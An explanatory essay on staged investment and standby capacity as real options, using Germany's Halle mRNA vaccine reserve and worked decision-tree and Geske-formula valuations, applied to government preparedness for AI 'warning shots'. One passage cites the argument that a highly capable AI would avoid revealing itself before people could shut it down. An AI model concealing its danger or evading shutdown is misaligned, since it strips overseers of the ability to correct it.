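# Staged investment and warm-standby capacity as options for later scale-up

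## Paying a little now for the ability to expand later

An option to expand is the ability, but not the obligation, to enlarge a programme later, on terms secured by an earlier payment. Governments and companies buy such options when they may one day need far more of something than they have now and could not produce it in time if they waited until the need was clear. Vaccine production is the best-known case. The same reasoning now appears in debates about AI safety.

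A vaccine plant in Halle, in eastern Germany, is an example of paying to keep capacity on standby. On 3 May 2022 the German government signed standby contracts with five manufacturers or partnerships to guard against another shortage like that of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts Signed for Rapid Availability of Vaccines* (2022). One contract went to WACKER, a Munich chemicals company, and its partner CordenPharma, which together promised capacity for 80 million doses of mRNA vaccine a year. According to WACKER's *Annual Report 2024*, the company put more than 100 million euros into the Halle site, built four production lines and hired over 100 people within a year, some of whom trained in virtual reality because their machines had not yet arrived. Officials confirmed that the plant was ready on 1 June 2024. The two companies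 now receive an "annual stand-by fee", according to WACKER's *Pandemic Preparedness*, whether or not anyone orders a dose.

The early payment that creates an option is its *premium*. At Halle, WACKER paid for the building, the equipment and the new staff, and the government buys its claim on the output through the contract. The *carrying cost* is the yearly cost of keeping capacity ready while nobody needs it. The government's draft budget for 2026 contained 336.1 million euros for the three standby contracts still running, including WACKER's, according to the *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 15* (2025) from the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ* lists the three contracts' combined reserved capacity as 240 million doses a year, so the budget works out at about 1.40 euros per reserved dose.

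If a pandemic comes, the government pays again. This later, larger payment is the *exercise cost*, which the holder of an option pays only if it decides to expand. The first order must cover at least 40 million doses, according to the Bundesregierung's *Aufgaben des neu errichteten Zentrums für Pandemie-Impfstoffe und Therapeutika* (2022), a reply to a parliamentary question. The reply gives no total cost because nobody could foresee whether or when the orders would come, how large they would be, or at what price. Deliveries must begin from the fourth month after the first order. That interval is the *activation time*, the time from the order to expand until useful output. It applies only to manufacturing, since the companies may not deliver a vaccine before regulators have licensed it.

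The alternative is a *late start*, beginning from nothing only after the need is clear. Halle took 25 months from signature to confirmed readiness, even though WACKER describes the construction time as a world record for a plant of its type. At that pace, a government that signed its first contract during an outbreak would wait about two years before the four months began. Germany is paying to avoid that wait. The European Union pays for something similar through EU FAB, a scheme for which HaDEA (2022), the EU's health and digital agency, announced a yearly budget of 160 million euros. The United States set up its own standby programme in 2012.

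### Real options

The oldest recorded example of such an option is Aristotle's story of the philosopher Thales, which Copeland and Keenan (1998) retell in the *McKinsey Quarterly*. Thales foresaw a large olive harvest and paid the owners of olive presses a small sum for the right to rent the presses at the usual rate. When the harvest came in, presses grew scarce, and Thales let them out at a higher price. The small sum was the premium and the usual rent was the exercise cost. In a bad year he would have lost only the premium. An option draws its value from uncertainty. If everyone had known that the harvest would be ordinary, the right would have been worthless, because the market rent would have matched the rent he had agreed.

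A financial option works the same way. It lets its holder buy or sell a traded asset, such as a share, at a fixed price within a fixed period. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton worked out a rigorous way to price options. Four years later the economist Stewart Myers argued that a firm's opportunities to grow resemble options, because the firm may invest in them later but need not. A literature on "real options" followed, in which the underlying asset is a factory, a mine or a research programme. Trigeorgis's primer, *Real Options*, lists options to defer a project, build it in stages, expand or shrink it, abandon it, and switch its inputs or outputs. Much of this work began from dissatisfaction with the usual calculation of net present value, which discounts a project's expected cash flows to today and subtracts the cost. That calculation assumes that managers keep to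 their original plan whatever happens.

Real options are harder to value and less reliable than financial ones. A reserve of trained staff has no market price, unlike a share. The cost of exercising a real option may also be unknown in advance, whereas a share option fixes it. The German government, for example, could not estimate the cost of its vaccine orders. A share option is free to store, but a real option often has a carrying cost because machines age and people forget their training or leave. A broker can deliver a share at once, but a factory takes months and may fail to deliver, so a buyer has to consider its *chance of working when called*, the probability that standby capacity delivers what its owner promised. German officials have audited Halle, but an audit is weaker evidence than a finished batch of pandemic vaccine.

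These differences limit how far the financial formulas carry over. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Adaptive Investment Management* (2016), a guide for transport planners, warns that the best-known formula assumes prices move continuously, while many of the risks to a road or a port come in jumps. The guide adds that planners usually need to know only whether a strategy that includes an option beats one that does not, rather than the option's exact value, and that rough bounds on the probabilities are often enough for that.

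### Four courses of action

The New Zealand guide considers a region in a long drought that could build a desalination plant for a billion dollars. To *commit fully now* would be a sound investment if the drought continues and a very expensive mistake if the rain returns. Copeland and Keenan would class this as a bet rather than an option, because the managers can no longer respond materially to what they learn. A bet may still be the right choice where the need is close to certain or there will be no second chance to build.

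The region could also *wait and do nothing*, which costs nothing today but ends in a water crisis if the drought continues. Trigeorgis counts the ability to defer as an option, but in his example an oil company holds a one-year lease on the land, which keeps the opportunity open while the company watches the oil price. A government that waits without a similar way to keep its opportunity open may lose the chance to act.

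The region could instead *invest in stages*. In the guide's version, it spends $50 million on a desk study and preparation, another $50 million on approvals, $100 million on the site and finally $800 million on construction, making each payment only if the drought has continued. The region loses $50 million if the rain returns after the study, or $200 million if it returns when the site is ready. This is a *compound option*, meaning that exercising one option buys another. The study buys the chance to seek approvals, and the approvals buy the chance to prepare a site.

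The last option is to *keep capacity on standby*, as at Halle. Someone has already built all or most of the capacity and pays to keep it ready.

Staging and standby both involve a small payment now and a larger one later, and people easily confuse them. Staging provides information and a first foothold. Copeland and Keenan imagine a company that can build a factory for $100 million at once, or spend $10 million on a pilot and, if it goes well, $110 million on the factory a year later. The pilot shows the company whether customers want the product, but it also makes the successful path more expensive and delays the factory by a year. Even after a successful pilot, a sponsor can lack the means to expand quickly. Standby provides that speed but teaches its owner very little. Nothing that happens in Halle, for example, helps the government judge whether a pandemic is coming. Staging therefore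 suits a buyer who doubts whether something will work or whether anyone will want it, while standby suits one who knows how to do it but not when it will be needed.

One programme may both provide information and shorten the time needed to expand. For the desalination plant, the desk study provides information, while the approvals and the prepared site mainly shorten the time to the first drinkable water. The German contracts were also staged. Companies had up to two years to qualify and entered the readiness phase only after officials had checked their preparations.

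Standby capacity can be cold, warm or hot. In *cold standby*, the equipment is stored without staff, like a desalination plant mothballed after the rain returns. In *warm standby*, people staff the capacity and test it at low output. In *hot standby*, it runs at or near full output, as when a factory that makes vaccines for sale needs only to change the product. Colder standby generally costs less to maintain and takes longer to activate, and it has a higher risk of unexpected problems when it is needed. WACKER calls Halle a "warm base", where equipment and staff are always on call. The company reserves half of the capacity for pandemic vaccine and uses the other half for paying customers, which keeps the staff in practice and brings in some income between emergencies.

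### Why the question arises for AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to act strongly only after a *warning shot*, an AI incident short of catastrophe that persuades many people the danger is serious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to build human-level AI, describes a common prediction that a "Chernobyl moment" will push rivals into cooperation. Waiting for such a moment is appealing because strict rules written too early may suppress useful technology to prevent harms that never occur.

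In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate very powerful AI systems if that proves necessary. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts this with industry self-regulation and with a precautionary approach that would restrict the most advanced models until developers prove them safe. In the terms used for the desalination plant, self-regulation comes close to waiting and the precautionary approach comes close to committing now. Winter and Bullock reject plain waiting because they expect that by the time the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response to work.

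A plan to act after the warning therefore depends on how fast the response can grow. In the Halle example, if the harm followed the warning by two months, the standby contract would be too slow to prevent it. If the harm followed by five years, starting only after the warning would work nearly as well and cost nothing beforehand. Standby is most useful between these extremes, and nobody knows how long the gap will be for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the case in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. That would leave less time to adapt, and the paper recommends that governments prepare emergency plans in advance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that expert estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude and that new capabilities can emerge abruptly. It argues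 that states need to settle who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Speed also affects the quality of the response. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as a warning shot that has already been fired. It argues that a government that fails to build capacity now may be left with only a crackdown or acquiescence at the next jump in AI capability. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that committing to a response in calm conditions can counteract panic and motivated reasoning later.

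The most serious objection is that the warning may never come. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not first make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down. Any survivable disaster would almost certainly involve a much weaker system, so it might not be evidence against stronger ones. If that is right, a reserve that waits for a disaster is worth little against the worst danger, and the case for committing now is stronger. A reserve's *trigger* is an event or measurement, agreed in advance, that prompts a decision to expand, renew or stop. The objection has less force if the trigger is something like a test result, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt first.

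*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* raises a separate doubt about how much a warning shot would change. In its model, the harm from a disaster falls equally on the developer who leads the race and the one who follows, so it cancels out when a developer compares the two positions. A warning shot that only frightens everyone therefore changes little, and it can even speed up a developer who trusts itself more than its rival to build the system safely. A warning shot matters more if it is severe enough to make regulators impose liability or otherwise change what the developers stand to gain. On this account, a warning shot helps through the measures that follow it, so it is more important to have those measures ready.

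A government, company or funder may be able to keep some AI safety capacities ready cheaply until a warning comes, but not others. The candidates include specialists, model testing, legal powers, research, security and verification equipment. Four *readiness tests* help to tell them apart: what the buyer must pay for beforehand, how fast the capacity decays, whether ordinary work exercises it, and how long it takes to activate.

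## How to value a project built in stages

A staged plan is worth its expected benefits minus its expected payments, counting each payment only in the cases where the sponsor would make it. Suppose a government estimates a 0.2 chance that it will need a programme. The programme is worth 300 units of money if needed and nothing otherwise. Preparation costs 20, and expansion to full size costs another 100. The example leaves out discounting, so a payment next year counts the same as one today.

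If the government pays for everything now, it spends 120 for an expected benefit of 0.2 × 300 = 60. The plan is worth −60, so it fails an ordinary net present value test.

Suppose instead that the government prepares now, waits to learn whether the need is real, and expands only if it is. Preparing costs 20. There is a one-in-five chance that the government then spends 100 to obtain 300, a gain of 200, so the plan is worth −20 + 0.2 × 200 = 20. The programme is the same as before, but the government no longer spends 100 in the four cases out of five where expansion would achieve nothing. This saves 80 on average, raising the programme's value from −60 to 20.

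The government can also split the preparation into a pilot costing 4 and a base costing 16. The pilot gives a favourable signal with probability 0.4, and after a favourable signal the need proves real half the time. An unfavourable signal rules the need out, because the favourable cases already account for the whole of the original 0.2. If the government buys the base only after a favourable signal, the plan is worth

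−4 + 0.4 × (−16 + 0.5 × 200) = 29.6.

The improvement of 9.6 comes from the 60 per cent of cases in which the government now avoids paying 16 for the base. The plan still loses money more often than not, so a sponsor who judged it by its usual result would think it a failure. The government loses 4 six times in ten, loses 20 twice in ten, and gains 180 twice in ten.

### Working backwards through the tree

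A planner can draw these possibilities as a decision tree, with a branch for each choice and each chance event, and solve it from the last decision to the first. The order matters because an early payment gets its value only from the later choices it makes possible.

The last decision is whether to expand. By then the government knows whether the need is real. If it is, paying 100 brings in 300, so expansion is worth 200. If it isn't, the government stops and this branch is worth zero. The 20 already spent on the pilot and the base does not count in either case, because the government cannot recover it.

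One step earlier, the government decides whether to buy the base for 16. After a favourable signal, it has an even chance of reaching the branch worth 200, so the base has an expected value of 100, or 84 after subtracting its price. After an unfavourable signal, the base would bring nothing, so the government stops. The base would be worth buying even on a much weaker signal, because the expected gain from expansion exceeds 16 whenever the chance of need is above 8 per cent.

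The first stage is a pilot with a 0.4 chance of reaching a position worth 84. That chance is worth 33.6, or 29.6 after subtracting the pilot's cost of 4. If the government's only alternative were to do nothing, it could pay up to 33.6 for the pilot. But it could also prepare at once, which is worth 20, so the pilot is worth at most 13.6 to it.

This method can justify a late payment in a plan that should never have begun. If the cost of expansion rose to 290 after the government had built the base, expanding would still be right when the need was real, because the government would pay 290 for a benefit worth 300. If the government had known that price at the start, it would not have bought the pilot or the base.

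The UK government's *Accounting for the effects of climate change*, a guide for officials, applies the same reasoning to a flood wall. A standard wall costs 100 and prevents 170 of flood damage if climate change turns out to be severe, which the guide treats as an even chance. Its expected value is 0.5 × 170 − 100 = −15. The alternative is to spend 60 on groundworks and another 50 on raising the wall if the severe case arrives. That costs 110 in the severe case, more than the standard wall, but only 60 in the mild one. Its expected value is 0.5 × (170 − 110) − 0.5 × 60 = 0. (The guide gives 5 because it enters the severe-case payoff as 70 instead of 60.) Staging therefore improves the project by 15, but only to break-even, so the case for it is weaker than the guide concludes. The guide adds that the upgradeable wall depends on monitoring, because officials have to know when the climate has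 crossed the threshold.

### Comparison with a late start

The alternatives to a staged plan so far have been to pay for everything or to do nothing, but a government can also start late. Suppose a late start costs the full 120 and delivers only 150, because much of the harm has happened by the time the programme is running. Starting late is then worth 0.2 × (150 − 120) = 6.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
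|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything now | 0.2 × 300 − 120 | −60 |
| Do nothing | none | 0 |
| Start late | 0.2 × (150 − 120) | 6 |
| Prepare now, expand if needed | −20 + 0.2 × 200 | 20 |
| Pilot, then base, then expansion | −4 + 0.4 × (−16 + 0.5 × 200) | 29.6 |

The late start's one advantage is that it costs nothing in the 80 per cent of cases where the need never appears. It matches the staged plan if it delivers an amount *L* for which 0.2 × (*L* − 120) = 29.6, so *L* = 268. A late start therefore beats the staged plan only if it would still deliver more than 268 of the 300, which means delay must destroy less than about 11 per cent of the programme's worth.

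After the pilot, a government with a favourable signal could still decline the base and wait for the late start. With these numbers, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, against 84 for buying the base. The gap would be smaller if starting late lost less value. Long construction lags widen the gap because they reduce the value of waiting.

### Geske's formula for an option on an option

The tree allows only a few outcomes. Financial economists usually assume that an asset's price moves continuously. In that setting a staged investment resembles a *call on a call*, a compound option in which one right to buy, or call, gives access to another. Geske (1979), in *The valuation of compound options*, extended the Black–Scholes formula to price it. Apart from one letter, the version below follows the notation of Kwok, in *Compound options*, an encyclopedia article:

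C = S e^(−qT₂) N₂(a₊, b₊; ρ) − X₂ e^(−rT₂) N₂(a₋, b₋; ρ) − X₁ e^(−rT₁) N(a₋)

with

a₊ = [ln(S/H) + (r − q + σ²/2) T₁] / (σ√T₁), and a₋ = a₊ − σ√T₁

b₊ = [ln(S/X₂) + (r − q + σ²/2) T₂] / (σ√T₂), and b₋ = b₊ − σ√T₂

ρ = √(T₁/T₂)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Symbol | Meaning in finance | Counterpart in a staged programme |
|---|---|---|
| C | Value today of the call on a call | The most the sponsor should pay for the pilot |
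| S | Price of the asset today | Current estimate of what the finished programme is worth |
| X₁, T₁ | Price of the second call, and the date for buying it | Cost of the base, and the date of that decision |
| X₂, T₂ | Price of the asset under the second call, and the date for buying it | Cost of expansion, and the date of that decision |
| r | Risk-free interest rate | The same |
| q | Income the asset pays its owner, as a yearly share of its price | Benefits that the sponsor misses while the programme does not exist |
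| σ | Volatility, the yearly standard deviation of the asset's returns | How far the estimated worth of the programme moves in a year |
| H | Asset price at T₁ at which the second call is worth exactly X₁ | Lowest estimate at which the base is worth buying |
| N(x) | Probability that a standard normal variable is below x | The same |
| N₂(x, y; ρ) | Probability that two such variables, with correlation ρ, are below x and y | The same |
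| ρ | Correlation between the price movements up to T₁ and up to T₂ | The same |
| a₊, a₋ | Distance of today's price from H, in standard deviations, after adjusting for growth | How likely the sponsor is to buy the base |
| b₊, b₋ | The same distance from X₂ | How likely the programme is to be worth its expansion cost |

Kwok explains the three terms. The first is the expected value of the asset, counted only when its price is above H on the first date and above X₂ on the second. The second is the expected payment of X₂ in those same cases. The third is the expected payment of X₁, which the holder makes whenever the price is above H on the first date, whatever the later price. The pilot in the invented programme can be valued with the same three terms. The government receives 300 with probability 0.2, pays 100 with probability 0.2 and pays 16 with probability 0.4, so the pilot is worth 60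 − 20 − 6.4 = 33.6 before its cost.

*Sequential Investment Options*, a textbook chapter on real options, works through a numerical example. A project is worth 100 today. The firm must pay 20 after one year to keep it alive and 80 after two years to complete it. Volatility is 20 per cent, and the interest rate and income rate are both 4 per cent. The formula gives a value of 7.18, and the firm should make the first payment only if the project is then worth at least 99.58. If the firm had to make both payments whatever happened, the same inputs would give a value of about −0.75.

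### Why wider uncertainty raises the value

The holder of an option can take the good outcomes and decline to pay for the bad ones. If the range of outcomes widens in both directions, the possible gains grow, but the most the holder can lose is still the payments already made.

Three versions of the invented programme show how a wider range of outcomes makes preparing more valuable. In each, the programme has an expected worth of 60, and the government can prepare for 20 and then decide whether to expand for 100. If the programme is certain to be worth 60, the government will never expand, so it does best to do nothing, which is worth zero. If the programme is worth 300 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, preparing is worth −20 + 0.2 × 200 = 20. If it is worth 600 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, preparing is worth −20 + 0.1 × 500 = 30. Paying for everything now is worth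 60 − 120 = −60 in all three versions, because a government that has committed to every payment gains nothing from a wider range.

This holds only if the uncertainty is resolved before the sponsor has to pay. A government that had to decide on expansion without knowing whether the need was real would have to pay 100 for an expected value of 60, so it would refuse. Its preparation would then have no value, however wide the range of outcomes.

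### Why public programmes use decision trees

Option pricing formulas rely on investors being able to trade the underlying asset. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 150 or 50 next year, and that interest rates are zero. An option to buy the share at 100 will pay 50 or nothing. An investor can get the same payoffs by buying half a share for 50, using 25 of their own money and 25 borrowed. The option must therefore cost 25, however likely the share is to rise, because traders could profit from any other price.

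That argument fails for a vaccine reserve or a flood wall, because nobody can buy shares in the outcome. Çetinkaya and Thiele's survey *Real Options* (2014) describes this as usual for real options. Analysts often substitute a traded asset whose price they expect to move in a similar way.

*The Options to Expand and to Abandon*, a chapter from a finance textbook, shows how much can depend on such a substitute. In its example, Ambev, a Brazilian drinks company, tries out a soft drink in large American cities. The trial costs $500 million and brings in $400 million, but it gives Ambev the option to launch the drink across the country within five years for $1 billion. Ambev currently expects that launch to bring in only $750 million. The chapter values the option at $203 million, which turns the trial's $100 million loss into a $103 million gain. The 35 per cent volatility used in the valuation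 comes from the share prices of small American drinks companies, and the chapter describes the five-year limit as arbitrary. With a volatility of about 17 per cent, the Black–Scholes formula would value the option at roughly $100 million, only enough to offset the trial's loss.

Some projects combine risks that markets price with risks that they do not. Smith and McCardle, in *Valuing Oil Properties*, give the example of an oil field, whose owner can hedge the oil price with futures contracts but cannot hedge the rate at which the reservoir will produce. According to *Reconciling Real Option Models*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck advise using decision trees where unpriced risks dominate. Those risks dominate in most public safety programmes. Using a traded asset as a substitute for an unpriced risk can also bias the valuation. According to Çetinkaya and Thiele, Vicky Henderson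 found in 2004 that an option to invest is worth less when the traded substitute is imperfect, and that its holder should invest sooner.

A decision tree can be as rigorous as an option formula. In *Valuing Risky Projects*, Smith and Nau showed that the two methods must agree when analysts apply both correctly, and that decision analysis also covers cases where markets price only some of the risks. However, a decision tree requires probabilities. The market price makes these unnecessary for a share, but a rare disaster has no such price, and there is often too little history to estimate the probabilities.

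The other assumptions behind Geske's formula also fit public programmes badly. Like the simpler formula that the New Zealand transport guide warns about, it does not allow for sudden jumps in value. It also fixes both payment dates in advance, but the timing of emergencies is unpredictable. *Sequential Investment Options* calls the fixed dates "mechanical" and finds that the value in its example rises from 7.18 to 7.86 if managers can choose when to make the final payment.

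The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which sets the rules for appraising public spending, suggests decision trees for sequential decisions, particularly ones that are costly to reverse. It also recommends real options analysis for very uncertain projects, but warns that guessed probabilities can introduce "spurious accuracy". Officials must report *switching values*, which, like the figure of 268, show how far an assumption would have to move before the preferred plan stopped being the best one.

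A switching value for the probability is even more useful when nobody knows the probability. Suppose the pilot never misses a real need, and half of its favourable signals prove right. If the chance of the need is *p*, the staged plan is worth 168*p* − 4 and the late start is worth 30*p*, so the staged plan is worth more when *p* is above about 2.9 per cent. Officials who disagreed over whether the chance was 5 per cent or 40 per cent could still agree on the plan. If a late start could deliver 250, however, the threshold would rise to about 10.5 per cent, and the 5 per cent estimate would favour the late start while the 40 per cent estimate would still favour the staged plan.

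Decision trees can become unwieldy, since ten successive yes-or-no events produce 1,024 paths. Analysts also tend to apply one discount rate throughout, although a project usually becomes less risky as its sponsor learns more. For a decision with three or four stages, these faults are smaller than the error from inventing a market price.

### Why the values of several options do not add up

Many projects contain several of the options on Trigeorgis's list. In a 1993 paper on option interactions, Trigeorgis showed that valuing each option separately and adding the results is generally wrong. He found that an additional option is usually worth less alongside other options than alone, and that it adds less value as the number of other options grows. The size of the effect depends on the types of option, their order, the time between them and how likely the holder is to exercise each one.

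The invented programme contains two such rights. The first is the right to refuse expansion once the government knows whether the need is real. By itself, this right raises the plan's value from −60 to 20, a gain of 80. The second is the right to stop after the pilot. To value it separately, suppose that a government that continues past the pilot must pay for both the base and the expansion, which together cost 116. The plan is then worth −4 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 300 − 116) = 9.6, a gain of 69.6 over −60.

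The two gains add up to 149.6, but having both rights raises the plan's value by only 89.6, to 29.6. The sum is 60 too high because it counts the same saving twice. Either right would save the government the 100 cost of expansion after an unfavourable signal, which comes 60 per cent of the time. If the government can already refuse expansion, the right to stop after the pilot adds only 9.6.

A business case that adds up the separate values of five kinds of flexibility will overstate the total, perhaps by a lot, but an analyst who leaves out a minor option may lose little accuracy. Trigeorgis also identified combinations in which options strengthen one another. Successive stages can do this, because a right to buy the base is worthless without a right to expand afterwards.

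### When a small first stage is worth nothing

A pilot's value comes from changing a later decision. Suppose the pilot in the example gives a favourable signal 40 per cent of the time, but the need has a 0.2 chance of arising whatever the signal. The base is then worth −16 + 0.2 × 200 = 24 after either result, so the government should buy it. The whole plan is worth 20, the same as preparing without a pilot. If the government trusted the signal and stopped whenever it was unfavourable, the plan would be worth only 5.6, slightly less than a late start.

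Learning also matters in more elaborate models. *Stepwise Investment Value under Stage Specific Parameters*, by Adkins and Paxson, compares building in two steps with building all at once, where the two steps cost more in total. It starts from a surprising result by Kort and colleagues (2010) that greater uncertainty made the single large investment relatively more attractive. In that earlier model, the firm learns nothing from running the first part of the project, and the first step is worth the sum of two separate options. Adkins and Paxson let the firm revise its estimates between the steps, and building in steps then becomes more attractive when the range of outcomes in the second step widens or its risk of failure falls. Wide uncertainty is therefore a poor argument for a pilot unless the pilot reduces it or gives the sponsor time to see how events develop.

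Preparation might also save no time, for example if the slow part of the work, such as training staff or obtaining a licence, could begin only after the emergency did. If the government built the base and still delivered only 150 after expanding, the gain from expansion would be 50 instead of 200. Preparing at once would then be worth −10 and the three-stage plan −0.4, both worse than a late start.

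*The Options to Expand and to Abandon* proposes a related test of whether the first investment is truly a prerequisite for the second. A firm cannot hold a patent without paying for the research or buying the patent from someone else, but Ambev could launch its drink nationally without a trial. The chapter also asks whether the first investment gives the firm an exclusive right or a lasting advantage. If Coca-Cola and Pepsi could copy a successful drink, they would benefit from what Ambev spent $100 million to learn. The prerequisite test applies fully to public sponsors, but they can usually set aside the concern about competitors, because a vaccine protects a country even if someone else developed it.

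Finally, the sponsor may be unable to pay for the expansion. An agency that can never raise 100 gains nothing from an option to spend it, and would lose the 4 or the 20 it had spent preparing. Suppose the agency learns only after building the base whether the legislature will approve the money. The three-stage plan then breaks even at a 26 per cent chance of approval. If the chance is between 16 and 26 per cent, the pilot is not worth starting, even though the base would be worth buying once the pilot was over.

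Companies avoid this problem by keeping cash or unused borrowing capacity, at some financial cost. *The Options to Expand and to Abandon* estimates that in 1999 the American retailer Home Depot gained about 1.64 per cent of its value a year from being able to borrow for unexpected projects. Using up that capacity would have cut its cost of capital by only 0.34 percentage points. The chapter notes that the first figure may be too high, because it assumes that a project the firm cannot fund at once is lost forever. In an emergency, that may be nearly true. A public programme can use a contingency fund or an advance authority to spend for the same purpose. Without either, a plan that pays for the option to expand does not ensure that the money to expand will be available.

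## How to value capacity kept on standby

A standby reserve has no set end date, unlike a staged plan, which ends once its sponsor learns whether the need is real. The reserve's owner pays every year to be ready for an emergency that could come next month or not for a century. The simplest way to value the reserve is to compare one year's expected benefit with one year's cost.

The expected yearly benefit is the product of four numbers:

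yearly chance of an emergency × chance of working when called × months saved × benefit per month

The months saved equal the time a late start would take minus the time needed to activate the reserve. Standby capacity is worthwhile if its expected yearly benefit exceeds the carrying cost plus the *annualised set-up cost*, which is the premium converted into a yearly charge.

Consider a reserve against an emergency that has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any year. The reserve has a 0.8 chance of working. If it works, help arrives four months sooner than after a late start, and each of those months is worth $2 billion. The expected benefit is

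0.03 × 0.8 × 4 × $2 billion = $192 million a year.

Suppose the reserve costs $500 million to set up and $45 million a year to staff and test. The annual charge for the $500 million covers interest and the replacement of equipment as it wears out. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, assume a discount rate of 4 per cent and depreciation of 8 per cent, which would make the charge 12 per cent of $500 million, or $60 million a year. Adding the $45 million for staff and testing brings the cost of the reserve to $105 million a year, which is $87 million less than its annual value.

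With the other numbers unchanged, the reserve breaks even if the yearly chance of an emergency is 1.6 per cent, if the reserve saves 2.2 months, or if its chance of working is 0.44. The rule leaves out the exercise cost, which is the cost of the expansion, because a government that starts late also has to pay it. If the reserve makes expansion cheaper, its yearly value also includes that saving multiplied by the yearly chance of an emergency and the chance that the reserve works.

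The benefit per month depends on what the analyst counts. *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024) estimates that having vaccines within 100 days of identifying the virus would have averted 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, and values the gain at $14.35 trillion by pricing years of life. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, cites a similar number of deaths in *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) but gives the economic gain as $1.4 trillion in productivity and $63 billion in hospital costs. An analyst who prices lives can therefore justify roughly ten times as much standby spending as one who counts only output and hospital bills.

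### The cost of a long wait

Upkeep costs $45 million a year, well below the expected benefit of $192 million. But if the chance of an emergency is 3 per cent a year, the average wait for the first one is 33 years, so the owner should expect to spend $45 million ÷ 0.03 = $1.5 billion on upkeep before the first use. Half of waits end within 23 years, but one in ten lasts more than 75 years, by which time upkeep has passed $3.3 billion.

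The reserve is still worth buying, because its first use brings an expected benefit of 0.8 × 4 × $2 billion = $6.4 billion. Discounting at 4 per cent a year reduces the expected upkeep from $1.5 billion to about $640 million in today's money, but it reduces the expected benefit in the same proportion, so the comparison between them does not change.

The long wait matters more for whether funding continues. There is a 74 per cent chance that a decade will pass without an emergency, so a finance ministry looking for savings will usually find ten years of bills and no visible result.

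### Why underfunded standby can be worse than none

The chance that standby capacity will work when needed depends partly on how much the owner spends on upkeep, which includes spare parts, exercises and the wages of people who know the equipment. If neglect cuts that chance from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected benefit falls from $192 million to $48 million a year.

If a ministry causes this by cutting upkeep from $45 million to $20 million, it saves $25 million a year and loses $144 million in expected benefit. The budget shows only the saving, because nobody sees the reserve's lower chance of working until an emergency or a realistic test. The reserve then costs $80 million a year, including the set-up charge, for an expected benefit of $48 million.

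The loss is larger if officials rely on the reserve. Suppose they wait two months for it to deliver before they admit it has failed and make a late start. Failure then costs two months at $2 billion each. With a 0.8 chance of failure, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.8 × 2 × $2 billion = $96 million a year, twice the benefit of $48 million. Even if the reserve were free, the government would be better off without it. With these numbers, that is true whenever the reserve's chance of working is below one third.

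Even a well-maintained plant may be unable to make the vaccine that is needed. Glennerster and colleagues divide vaccines into those that use mRNA and those that use other technologies. They assume that, against a new disease, there is a 50 per cent chance that both kinds succeed, a 15 per cent chance that only mRNA vaccines do, and a 15 per cent chance that only the other kind does. A reserve of only mRNA plants would therefore have a suitable vaccine to make 65 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a reserve that covered both kinds.

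Suppliers can fail too. *Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience and International Cooperation* (Bown, Snyder and Staiger, 2022) models an American vaccine programme that needs foreign ingredients, and assumes a 50 per cent chance that the foreign government bans exports in a crisis. The programme's net benefits are then 60 per cent lower than with domestic ingredients. The possible export ban accounts for two thirds of the loss, and the rest arises because the American government offers smaller subsidies when part of the money would go to foreign firms as profit. In the invented example, a plant with a 0.9 chance of working and a supplier with a 0.5 chance of delivering would together have a 0.45 chance of success, barely above break-even.

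### Choosing between cold, warm and hot standby

The reserve valued above could be the warm one of three designs. The table gives invented figures for all three, using the same 3 per cent yearly chance and $2 billion a month as before.

| Standby | Chance of working | Months saved | Expected benefit ($m a year) | Total cost ($m a year) | Net benefit ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.5 | 3 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
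| Warm | 0.8 | 4 | 192 | 105 | 87 |
| Hot | 0.9 | 5 | 270 | 250 | 20 |

The owner should move to a warmer level of standby only if the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost. Going from cold to warm is worthwhile because it adds $102 million of benefit at an extra cost of $75 million. Going from warm to hot would add $78 million of benefit at an extra cost of $145 million, so the owner should not do it, even though the total benefit of hot standby also exceeds its total cost.

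The best level of standby depends on how likely the emergency is. With these figures, no standby is worth buying if the yearly chance is below 1 per cent. Cold standby is best from 1 to about 2.2 per cent, warm standby from there to about 5.6 per cent, and hot standby above that. A higher benefit per month lowers all these thresholds.

A government that faces several dangers on a fixed budget may choose several cold reserves over one warm reserve. Three cold reserves against three separate emergencies would cost $90 million a year and bring a net benefit of $180 million. One warm reserve would cost $105 million and bring a net benefit of $87 million.

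Cold standby can consist of stored equipment or reserved space rather than an idle factory. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) recommends stockpiling bioreactors and other inputs, or keeping spare capacity to make them, so that manufacturers can expand faster and more cheaply in the next pandemic. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a World Bank chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, suggests paying manufacturers a retainer to keep room for extra production lines and store some of the equipment on site.

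### Selling the capacity for ordinary use

Renting out standby capacity for routine production can cover much of its carrying cost. Glennerster and colleagues assume that owners of reserve vaccine plants could recover 70 per cent of the yearly cost this way. If the hot reserve in the table recovered the same share, its net cost would fall from $250 million to $75 million a year, and its net benefit would rise to $195 million, the highest of the three.

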